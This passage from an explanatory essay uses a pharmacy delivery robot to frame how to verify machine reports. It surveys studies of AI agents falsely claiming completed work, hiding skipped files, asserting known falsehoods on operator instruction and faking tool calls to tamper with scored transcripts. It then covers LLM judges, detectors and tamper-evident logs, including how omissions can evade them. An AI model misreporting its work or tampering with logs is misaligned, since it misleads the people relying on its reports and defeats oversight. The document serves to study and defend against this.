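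meaning that, from B's point of view, deletion happens at some time in the next 90 days. A cannot observe this, so three requirements take its place. Before receiving the data, B must agree in a message to audits and to a penalty. On day 90, A decides whether to investigate and, if so, asks an auditor, who answers within a day. If the auditor reports a violation, A imposes the penalty the next day. A can check every one of these steps, because each is either its own action or a message it receives.

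The second way is to require the recipient to deliver evidence without being asked, either once or at regular intervals, such as the results of an audit by a trusted third party. The third is to restrict what the recipient can do, as digital rights management does when it allows a film to play only in certain software.

All three change what the verifier can conclude. In the worked example, A can establish that B accepted audits and that the auditor reported no violation. To conclude that B deleted the data, A must also assume that the auditor can find every copy and investigates whenever there is a breach. Since the auditor doesn't know when a breach will happen, only constant auditing is sure to catch it. If audits are random, B may keep the data undetected, and the arrangement works only as far as the threat of a penalty deters B. Hilty and colleagues accept this loss and describe the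 substitute as usually only an approximation of the original policy.

Disclosure is harder still, because the monitor may be unable to audit everyone who could have received the data. Technical restrictions help prevent careless disclosure, but a determined recipient can record whatever the software displays. It is simpler for the pharmacy to withhold the patient's name and give the robot a parcel number and a locker code that stops working at 14:30.

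## How often do machines report work as done when it was not?

If robots wrongly reported "delivered" only once in a million jobs, the pharmacy could trust their self-reported receipts without checking the locker. Software agents built on language models wrongly report work as done far more often. Published rates range from 3% to over 90%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied file reviews that agents had left incomplete. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service jobs that had failed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored agents in simulated homes on every task, finished or not.

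| Study | The report | What the researchers checked it against | Main percentages are shares of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Final account of a file review | The files whose text reached the agent | Incomplete reviews |
| Advani | Last message to the customer | The final state of the database | Failed jobs |
| Chen and colleagues | Status at the end of a household task | The state of the simulated home | All tasks |

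The pharmacy needs a different figure, the share of "delivered" messages that are false. Each study contains enough data for a rough estimate.

### Reviews that skipped files

In OverclaimBench, the test that Smyth and colleagues built, an agent has to review a collection of files and write a short brief. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog, with between 100 and 519 files each. Every collection fits into the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of each proprietary model, so lack of room does not explain a skipped file. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

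Software searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one such line had reached the agent. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of unopened files and classified what the agent had written about the gap.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | n/a |
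| It left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, either because they made an explicit false claim or because they didn't mention the unopened files. The prompt had asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review, so the reports that said nothing left a direct question unanswered. More than half of the explicit claims to have completed the review (409 of 775) were false, even assuming that all 366 complete reviews made that claim. Counting unopened files also understates how much the agents skipped, because 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

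The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only eight of its 82 incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 54. A ranking by explicit false claims alone would put Grok-4.6 well ahead of Opus 5, although a larger share of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading. Silence is also harder for a creditor to challenge. If a robot sends the pharmacy a list of good temperature readings and doesn't mention a fifteen-minute gap, the pharmacy has no false statement to contradict.

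Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew to look further. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim therefore does not itself cause the miss, but it gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

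Some of the tools let an agent delegate parts of a job to subagents, which it starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation on six models in another 1,200 runs, ordering it in half of them and forbidding it in the rest. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A smaller share of the incomplete reviews made explicit false claims, but the share that didn't mention the missing work grew by more. The overall rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were close to 100% with or without delegation.

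This comparison is imperfect because delegation changed which reviews were incomplete, and those still incomplete may have been the hardest. Misleading reports fell from 276 in the 600 runs without delegation to 183 in the 600 runs with it. A creditor who receives a single report is therefore less likely to be misled if the agent delegated, but has even less reason to expect a warning if something is missing.

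None of these rates describes agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios long and demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Refunds that never reached the database

Advani used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. At the end of each run, software compares the final state with the one the task required. Agents from eight model families completed the task in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

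Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Words such as "successfully" marked a false claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both patterns or neither counted as ambiguous. In a manual check of 200 failures, 91.5% of the labels were right.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False claims of success (share of failures) | Honest failures (share of failures) |
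|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed, so 45% is the wrong number for that customer. There were 616 false claims in all. If every completed task also ended with a claim of success, the share of false claims among all such claims was

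616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%

The same calculation gives 11 to 12% for the airline and the shop, and 0.4% for telecom. These are estimates, because Advani did not classify the final messages of successful runs, and some ambiguous messages may have been false claims. They are much less alarming than 45%, but a pharmacy could hardly accept that one in nine "delivered" messages is false.

The telecom figure may be low because agents make fewer false claims when a second party can check them. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the database, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can check whether a repair worked. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and contains just 15 false claims. Its tasks also differ from the others, since troubleshooting a device is not much like paying a refund. The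 labels could contribute too, because one of the phrases that marks a false claim is a refund of a stated amount, which a telecom agent has less occasion to write. And a customer who can check might lower the figure without making the agent any more accurate, by objecting to a false claim before the conversation ends. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

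The study also found that agents reported success in 75.8% of failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps and then write "success" or "fail" into a database. That figure covers only runs in which agents of two particular designs stated a result. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from about 2024, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Advani excluded two other designs because their agents wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened. Reports from those agents carry no information, but a verifier who sees only one receipt cannot tell that the agent always writes "success".

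### Finished work that goes unreported

Machines also fail to report work they have finished. A robot may put the parcel into locker 4 and then drive around the building until its battery runs low, without reporting the delivery. Most robot benchmarks record a single result per task, so they cannot distinguish this error from a failure to deliver or a false claim of delivery.

VIGIL, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, records two. It consists of 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object, moving it, or determining whether a lamp is on. The agent sees only the view from its own camera and receives no signal that an action worked. To end a task properly it must issue a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", which software compares with the true state of the home. For each task:

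- **W** (world completion) is 1 if the goal condition holds when the task ends, and 0 otherwise;
- **B** (benchmark success) is 1 if W is 1 *and* the agent's last action is a report that matches the state of the home, and 0 otherwise.

The gap W − B, averaged over all tasks, is the share of tasks that ended with the goal met but not correctly reported by the agent. For the open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B, W was 39.9% and B was 17.4%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points, or 225 of 1,000 tasks. In 201 of those 225, the agent used up its allowed steps without reporting at all, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements around the home. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had almost the same W, 40.4%, but a B of 37.1%, so a verifier relying on reports alone would judge it about twice as capable as InternVL3.5-38B.

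The gap between W and B doesn't count false claims of success, because a task that fails in the world has W = 0 and B = 0 whatever the agent reports. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, had a gap of only 4.1 points but issued false reports in 69.9% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest B of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, with correctly reported achievements in 56.4% of tasks and false reports in 24.6%. False reports were therefore about 30% of the two combined.

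Chen and colleagues also gave the agents two extra signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Physical robots often have comparable signals from their motors and joints. With the extra signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by nearly as much. With Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23.0 points, but tasks that ended without any report rose by 8.5 points and B rose by only 0.9. Better information about movement evidently does not help every model recognise when a task is finished.

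The tests used one simulator and one set of rules, so they do not give an error rate for physical robots. They do show that a missing report is weak evidence that the work was not done. If the pharmacy treats a missing report as a failure and sends a second robot, the patient may receive two parcels. A sensor in the locker would correct both kinds of error.

### Reports from real coding work

The results above all come from tasks that researchers set. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead examined real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its statements with the records of the work before it. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. That count includes reports on work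 that succeeded, so 37% is not the share of jobs left unfinished.

They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the branch was in the wrong repository. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A receipt with separate fields for the object and the version would have made both mistakes easier to find.

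This second collection includes only problems that somebody noticed, so its proportions may not hold for unnoticed errors. The developers had also chosen to log their sessions in public repositories, and the proportions could differ for company software.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build and modify other agents. The records contradicted nine of the coding agents' final reports, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a verifier can give more weight to an admission of unfinished work than to a claim of completion, since an executor whose training or operator favours success has little reason to invent a failure.

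Developers have begun to measure the problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. That is encouraging, but a creditor cannot tell from a comparison with earlier models how often to expect a false claim. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the company's June card, describes the earlier Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

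In the September card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when an operator's standing instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This matters for receipts because the operator of a robot or agent writes those instructions and may want the creditor to believe that the work is done.

### Mistake, training or deceit

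A false report can be an honest mistake by a system that misjudged the situation. Chen and colleagues found that between 65% and 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal. The model may have misread what its camera showed, or it may report "success" to end a task regardless of what it has seen, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

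OverclaimBench gives a different example of what may be a mistake. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a defective proof, and in some runs the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct, textbook form. In those runs, it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the text in the file. Smyth and colleagues present this as an interpretation, since the model could also have found the defect and lost track of it before writing the report.

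Training could produce false reports without any misjudgement of this kind. Developers reward models for results that a person or a program judges to be good. If the judge sees only a convincing summary, claiming to have read 240 files earns as much reward as reading them and takes far less work. Admitting that 40 files remain unread may even earn less than falsely claiming to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a second explanation. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on long jobs.

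There is some evidence for the first route. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. For o3's successor, GPT-5, the company added training on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. This suggests that the remedy had not carried over to long file reviews, but nobody has tested the same models without the training, so it may still have had some effect.

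A false report is deceit only if the system represents the claim as false and makes it in order to mislead. The OverclaimBench transcripts show that the agent had access to evidence against its claim, but not that it used that evidence when writing the report. The prompts neither told the agent to lie nor put it under pressure. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents is harder to explain as a mistake. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with those transcripts.

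The pharmacy can decide whether the delivery obligation was met without knowing why the software's report was false. The obligation concerns a parcel in a locker, and an empty locker at 14:00 has the same consequence whether the software misread an image, learned to sound successful or set out to mislead. Singh's argument that commitments do not depend on intentions applies to false reports too.

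The cause matters when the pharmacy chooses its checks. If errors are accidental and unrelated to the checks, a random sample of deliveries will give a fair estimate of how many go wrong. If training has taught the executor to satisfy whoever checks, errors may concentrate where nobody looks, and any evidence the executor can write or edit will become unreliable first. A verifier can allow for this second possibility without proving it.

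### Using a second model to check the first

The obvious remedy is to have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the work was done. Advani tested five such judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each gave a score for how likely a run was to be a false success. Advani measured the scores by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one false success and one true success at random, and let s be the score for each. Then

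AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true)

It is the probability that the judge finds the false one more suspicious, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.65 in the customer-service runs under any of five sets of instructions, and supplying the full task specification did not help. The best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. The judges seem to have treated confident wording, which false successes contain, as evidence of completed work. In a separate comparison among failed runs, they rated false claims of success as more complete than honest admissions of failure.

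Much simpler programs did better. One kind of detector counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and learns from labelled examples which of them accompany false claims. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on, and it ran more than 3,000 times faster than a judge.

Advani also compares the two methods for a company whose staff can check 10% of runs. The detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the detector's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test, which used a deliberately balanced sample. If 45 of every 100 runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags ten runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so it is better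 to compare the AUROC scores of 0.64 and 0.83.

Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 runs end with a claim of success and 70 of the claims are false. The detector flags 100 runs, including about 50 of the false successes, and misses the other 20. By checking only the flagged runs against the database, staff would find most of the false successes with a tenth of the work of checking every run. About 2% of the unflagged runs would be false successes, compared with 7% of all runs.

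Half the flags are wrong, so a flag still doesn't prove that a particular refund is missing. A customer may also have gone unpaid in a run that wasn't flagged. The detector has learned how false claims tend to be worded in one line of business. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.67. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for both detectors and judges. The detector also needs labelled examples, so somebody must first check a number of runs against the database.

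Newer models are better at judging reports, at least when they can compare them with detailed records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding reports and the records of the preceding work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then used the same model to build a more structured checker, FaithDetector, which examines each claim for the types of error they had found earlier. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, rose from 80.42% to 93.06%.

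These percentages are not comparable with Advani's 0.65 and 0.83, because both the measure and the task differ. Advani's judges decided whether a whole job had succeeded, while FaithDetector compares individual statements with commands and their output. Still, Advani's pessimism about judges probably applies less to current models than to the five tested, which are all much older than GPT-6 Astra.

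FaithDetector still accepts some claims it should reject and rejects some it should accept. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. Whether such an alarm is useful depends on what relies on the file. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support a human reviewer, who should check the evidence before acting on it.

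The annotators and FaithDetector also assumed that the work records were accurate. This is usually reasonable in a coding session, where the tools record each command and its output as it happens. But a robot's log may come from the same software that writes its receipt. If the log shows that the gripper never opened, a judge can see that this contradicts "delivered at 13:58" on the receipt. If the software never recorded what the gripper did, or somebody altered the entry and the judge doesn't notice, the judge will find no contradiction.

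## What does a signed, tamper-evident log prove, and what does it leave open?

The pharmacy can check the robot's report against the robot's log only if it has reason to rely on the log. Cryptography can reveal whether anyone has changed the entries since the robot wrote them, but not whether the robot left an event out.

### Four entries in a hash chain

Suppose the log of one trip has four entries:

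1. 13:20, parcel P-308 loaded
2. 13:25, box at 11 °C
3. 13:40, box at 6 °C
4. 13:55, fire door closed, parcel still on board

The operator would probably like to lose entries 2 and 4. In a hash chain, every entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If E1 is the whole first entry and H is the hash function, then

E2 = (H(E1), "13:25, box at 11 °C")

E3 = (H(E2), "13:40, box at 6 °C")

E4 = (H(E3), "13:55, fire door closed, parcel still on board")

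A verifier recomputes each hash and compares it with the one stored in the next entry.

| What somebody does | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Changes 11 to 7 in entry 2 | Yes, because entry 3 contains the hash of the original |
| Deletes entry 2 | Yes, because entry 3 refers to an entry that is missing |
| Swaps entries 2 and 3 | Yes, because the stored hashes no longer match the order |
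| Changes or deletes entry 4 | No, because no later entry contains its hash |
| Changes entry 2 and rebuilds entries 3 and 4 | No, because the new chain is consistent |
| Never writes entry 2 | No, because the chain never contained it |

If the robot signs every entry, an outsider without its key cannot alter entry 4 or rebuild the chain, but can still delete entry 4. An operator who holds the key can do all three.

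### Protecting entries written before a break-in

An older design deals with a machine that behaves properly until an attacker takes it over. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a machine U that keeps a log and occasionally contacts a trusted machine T. Both know a secret starting key A₀. For entry number j, U computes

Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry, entry type)

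Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

The Y values form a hash chain. Z is a message authentication code, a short check value that only someone with the key Aⱼ can compute. U then destroys Aⱼ and keeps only the next key. Because nobody can reverse a hash function, an attacker who captures U after entry t gets the key for entry t+1 but cannot compute the earlier keys. This protection of earlier entries is called forward integrity. T still has A₀, so it can compute every key.

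If a thief takes over the robot at 13:30, he cannot change or delete the 13:25 reading without T noticing at the next contact. When the log ends normally, U writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so the thief cannot shorten a finished log and give it a valid new ending.

Schneier and Kelsey note that once an attacker takes over U, the untrusted machine that keeps the log, the attacker can make it write anything, including a series of ordinary entries. They add that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting a log. It can only reveal the deletion, and only if U eventually contacts T, the trusted machine.

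The pharmacy's dispute may be with the operator rather than a thief, in which case there may never have been an honest period to protect. The operator's software can drop the 11 °C reading at 13:25, and an operator who kept a copy of A₀ can compute every later key.

### Short proofs about long logs

To check a hash chain, a verifier needs every entry between the two points of interest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at about 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their alternative returns a proof of about 3 KB. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. For the robot's four entries, leaving out some formatting, the calculation is

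a = H(E1), b = H(E2), c = H(E3), d = H(E4)

ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(ab ‖ cd)

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. For entry 2, the operator sends the entry and the hashes a and cd. The pharmacy computes b from the entry, then ab, then the root, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The proof needs two hashes for four entries and one more each time the log doubles. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a design for recording what agents do on a personal computer, reports 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

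A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the pharmacy received the value ab at 13:30, when the log had two entries, and later receives the root for four entries. The operator sends cd, and the pharmacy checks that H(ab ‖ cd) equals the new root. If it does, the first two entries are unchanged. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, these proofs took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, depending on how far apart the two versions were.

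Neither proof shows that the operator has returned every receipt that matches a query. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts signed by the receiving side, gives the example of a log operator who returns only ten of the twenty matching receipts, and those ten pass every check. One remedy is to send receipts to several independent logs, so that no single operator can hide a receipt.

Crosby and Wallach offer another method, in which whoever adds an entry can flag it, for instance as "above 8 °C". Each node of the tree then carries a mark if any entry beneath it is flagged, and the hashes cover these marks. When the pharmacy asks for all flagged entries, the operator must open every marked branch, so the pharmacy can tell if a flagged entry is missing from the answer. This works only for properties chosen before the log was started and relies on correct flags, and it cannot detect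 a reading that never entered the log.

### Why somebody else must hold a checkpoint

All these proofs compare the log with a value the verifier already has. Such a value, signed and stored with the number of entries it covers, is called a checkpoint. If no outsider holds a checkpoint, the operator can rewrite the whole log and compute a new root to match.

Suppose that at 13:45 the robot sends the pharmacy a checkpoint covering the first three entries. The operator can no longer alter or remove the 11 °C reading without creating a mismatch. But entry 4 came later, so the operator can delete it and the log will still match the checkpoint. Only a checkpoint made after 13:55 would reveal the deletion, so the operator has until the next checkpoint to remove a new entry undetected.

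Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, considers this kind of shortening the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt an operator wants to hide is usually the latest. Storing a checkpoint next to the receipts helps little, since anyone who can delete the receipts can delete the checkpoint too. Under Farley's rules, a verifier without an outside checkpoint must not report a set of receipts as complete.

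The operator could also keep two logs, one with the 11 °C reading to show the pharmacy and one without it to show the insurer. Each log would be consistent with its own checkpoints. The pharmacy and the insurer would discover this only by comparing what they had received. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume at least one honest auditor who receives checkpoints from several sources and demands consistency proofs between them. If the operator knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries it covers.

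Machines can hold checkpoints for each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension in which two machines exchange their current hash values and each records the other's in its own log. A robot could do this with every locker it visits, though the exchange adds little if the same company runs both.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system that chains an agent's actions, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and publishes a value for each group as a checkpoint on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often their verifier detected the tampering.

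| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate results from the test design. The chain missed one position in ten, the final entry. Someone picking entries at random would hit that one only once in 10,000 tries, but operators with something to hide do not pick at random. The 100% rate for the Merkle trees depends on the verifier having the original tree to compare with. If an attacker has taken over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, detecting the cut requires a copy stored elsewhere.

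Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds with the full system, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. Based on fees measured on a test network and assumed prices, publishing a checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. At one event per second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to revise an entry before the next checkpoint. Publishing every ten events would shorten that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the secondary network to $22.95.

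### Who signs an agent's receipts

Several current proposals combine these tools, but different parties sign and the signatures cover different things.

Farley's receipts come from a gateway, software that sits between an agent and its tools and controls which ones the agent may use. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, defines a signed record of each action, which an outside log can register. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an internet architecture for such logs. Zhang's log belongs to a kernel, a trusted program through which agents on a computer must submit their actions. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls.

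| Proposal | Who holds the signing key | What the signature covers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | The issuer of the decision, such as a gateway | The tool's name, the decision, the time and any policy digest | Whether the tool ran, and with what result |
| Toraman | The issuer of the record, sometimes with a second key for an outer envelope | The recorded action, the verdict, the type of party behind the action and any named policy | Whether the inputs were true and the physical effect occurred |
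| Zhang | The kernel | The root of the log | Whether the agent really did what it reported |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The recorder, through its blockchain account | A value for each group of events | Whether any action bypassed the recorder |

If Farley's gateway allows the robot to use a tool called "open locker", the receipt proves that the robot had permission. It doesn't prove that the arm moved, because none of the signatures comes from the locker. The format also forbids raw tool arguments, so the locker number may appear only inside a digest.

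An issuer can attach evidence signed by another party. Farley's rules require the verifier to get that party's key from a source outside the receipt and to have grounds to believe that the issuer does not control the party. Otherwise, the evidence counts as the issuer's own statement. Even a genuine outside signature covers only the attached claim, not the decision, so an issuer can reuse it in many receipts.

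Toraman's format allows for an outside log, whose operator signs a proof that it registered the receipt. In the abstract of the June version, Toraman wrote that registration would prevent an issuer from showing different histories to different people. Toraman withdrew this claim in the August version, because a person holding a receipt offline would also need consistency proofs and somebody to monitor the log. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, specifies that the agent's operator issues the records and an independent custodian runs the log. The custodian can later prove what the agent's operator submitted, but cannot know what the operator kept back. These documents and Farley's are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards.

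Zhang lists completeness among five guarantees, but it covers only actions that an agent submits to the kernel, is permitted to take, and has enough resource budget for. The agent does the work itself and reports the result, and the kernel checks only the format of that report. Forbidden requests leave no entry, so an auditor would not see that the agent had tried. In one test with 20 requests, the kernel recorded the 15 permitted ones and nothing about the other five.

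Zhang also excludes anyone with full administrator rights, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the log. That is reasonable for the intended user, who owns the computer and wants an accurate record of what the agents on it did. But with a delivery robot, the pharmacy needs to check the computer's owner.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event gets there. If an operator drops an event before it reaches the recorder, the log will show no gap.

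### Two histories that leave the same log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that applying better cryptography to the same entries cannot close this gap. Zhao considers claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Each claim must specify, before anyone examines the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is supported, contradicted or undecidable. These verdicts correspond to kept, broken and undetermined for a single obligation.

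The proof uses a simple model:

- The agent and its operating team count as one audited party. This party keeps its own records, with or without signatures, and can leave actions out of them but never invents any.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them.
- A world is one possible history of the period, together with the records it leaves.
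- A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

By Zhao's lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the records it reads would be exactly the same whether the claim is true or false. Because the records are the same, the rule must return the same verdict in both cases. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong if the claim is false, or "contradicted", which would be wrong if it is true.

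A rule that reads only the audited party's records can never return "supported". It cannot do so if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the records would be identical in a second world with one more action that violates the policy and that the audited party leaves out, so by the lemma the rule cannot return "supported". The same holds if the rule also reads independent records, as long as a violating action could always occur without changing them.

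Signatures make no difference to this argument. The omitted action changes none of the entries, so every signature and every link in the chain remains valid. A checkpoint held by the pharmacy doesn't help either, because it fixes the list that the operator chose to submit. (In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over an agent system's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.)

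In one case, the robot's sensor takes three readings, all below 8 °C, and the robot logs them. In another, the sensor also takes a fourth reading, of 11 °C, which the software discards. The pharmacy receives the same three signed entries in both cases, so it can't tell from them whether the robot met its cold requirement.

### Three logged emails and four delivered

Zhao works through an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. For each external email with an attachment, the firm's policy requires a person to have approved a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

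The agent's log for the period is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails, but the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

Suppose each of the three logged emails has a matching grant. An auditor who reads only the agent's log and the grants will find everything in order, but cannot return "supported", because the agent could have sent a fourth email without changing either record. The gateway's record shows that there was a fourth email, for which the server holds no grant.

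The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The policy covers only the agent's emails, so Zhao's verdict on the fourth is "undecidable". The auditor could decide if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message. If the agent sent the fourth email, it would contradict the claim. If a person sent it, the policy would not apply to it, and the claim would be supported as long as the gateway's record was complete and the other three emails conformed.

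### Why a single exception is enough to refute

Another email in the example does contradict the claim. The agent sent a document to a press address after somebody clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it, and the server's complete log contains no grant for it. Together, these records prove that the agent sent an email without a grant, so the auditor can conclude that the claim is false even if half the other records are missing.

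Supporting the claim that the commitment was kept takes far more evidence. The auditor needs evidence that rules out any unrecorded violation during the whole period, plus proof that each recorded email conformed. The same is true of the robot's duty to keep the parcel cold.

Refutation can also require a complete record, when the violation is that something is missing. In the example, the auditor finds no grant for a third email, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may have existed, so the verdict is "undecidable". If the operator says the pharmacy cancelled the order, the pharmacy can likewise refute this from its own records only if it logs every cancellation it sends.

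Zhao applies the same reasoning to approvals. If only the agent's software records that a person approved an action, the software could have written the same entry when nobody had approved it. A robot's log entry reading "pharmacy approved late delivery" therefore cannot prove that the pharmacy released the robot from the 14:00 deadline.

### Testing the assumptions

Current agents often report work they have not done, which violates the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. The impossibility result still holds without that assumption, because false entries only add possible worlds and make support harder to establish. Refutation, however, becomes weaker. In the case of the press email, the gateway proved the delivery, but only the agent's log showed that the agent, rather than a person, sent it. An agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so the conclusion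 is still likely but no longer certain.

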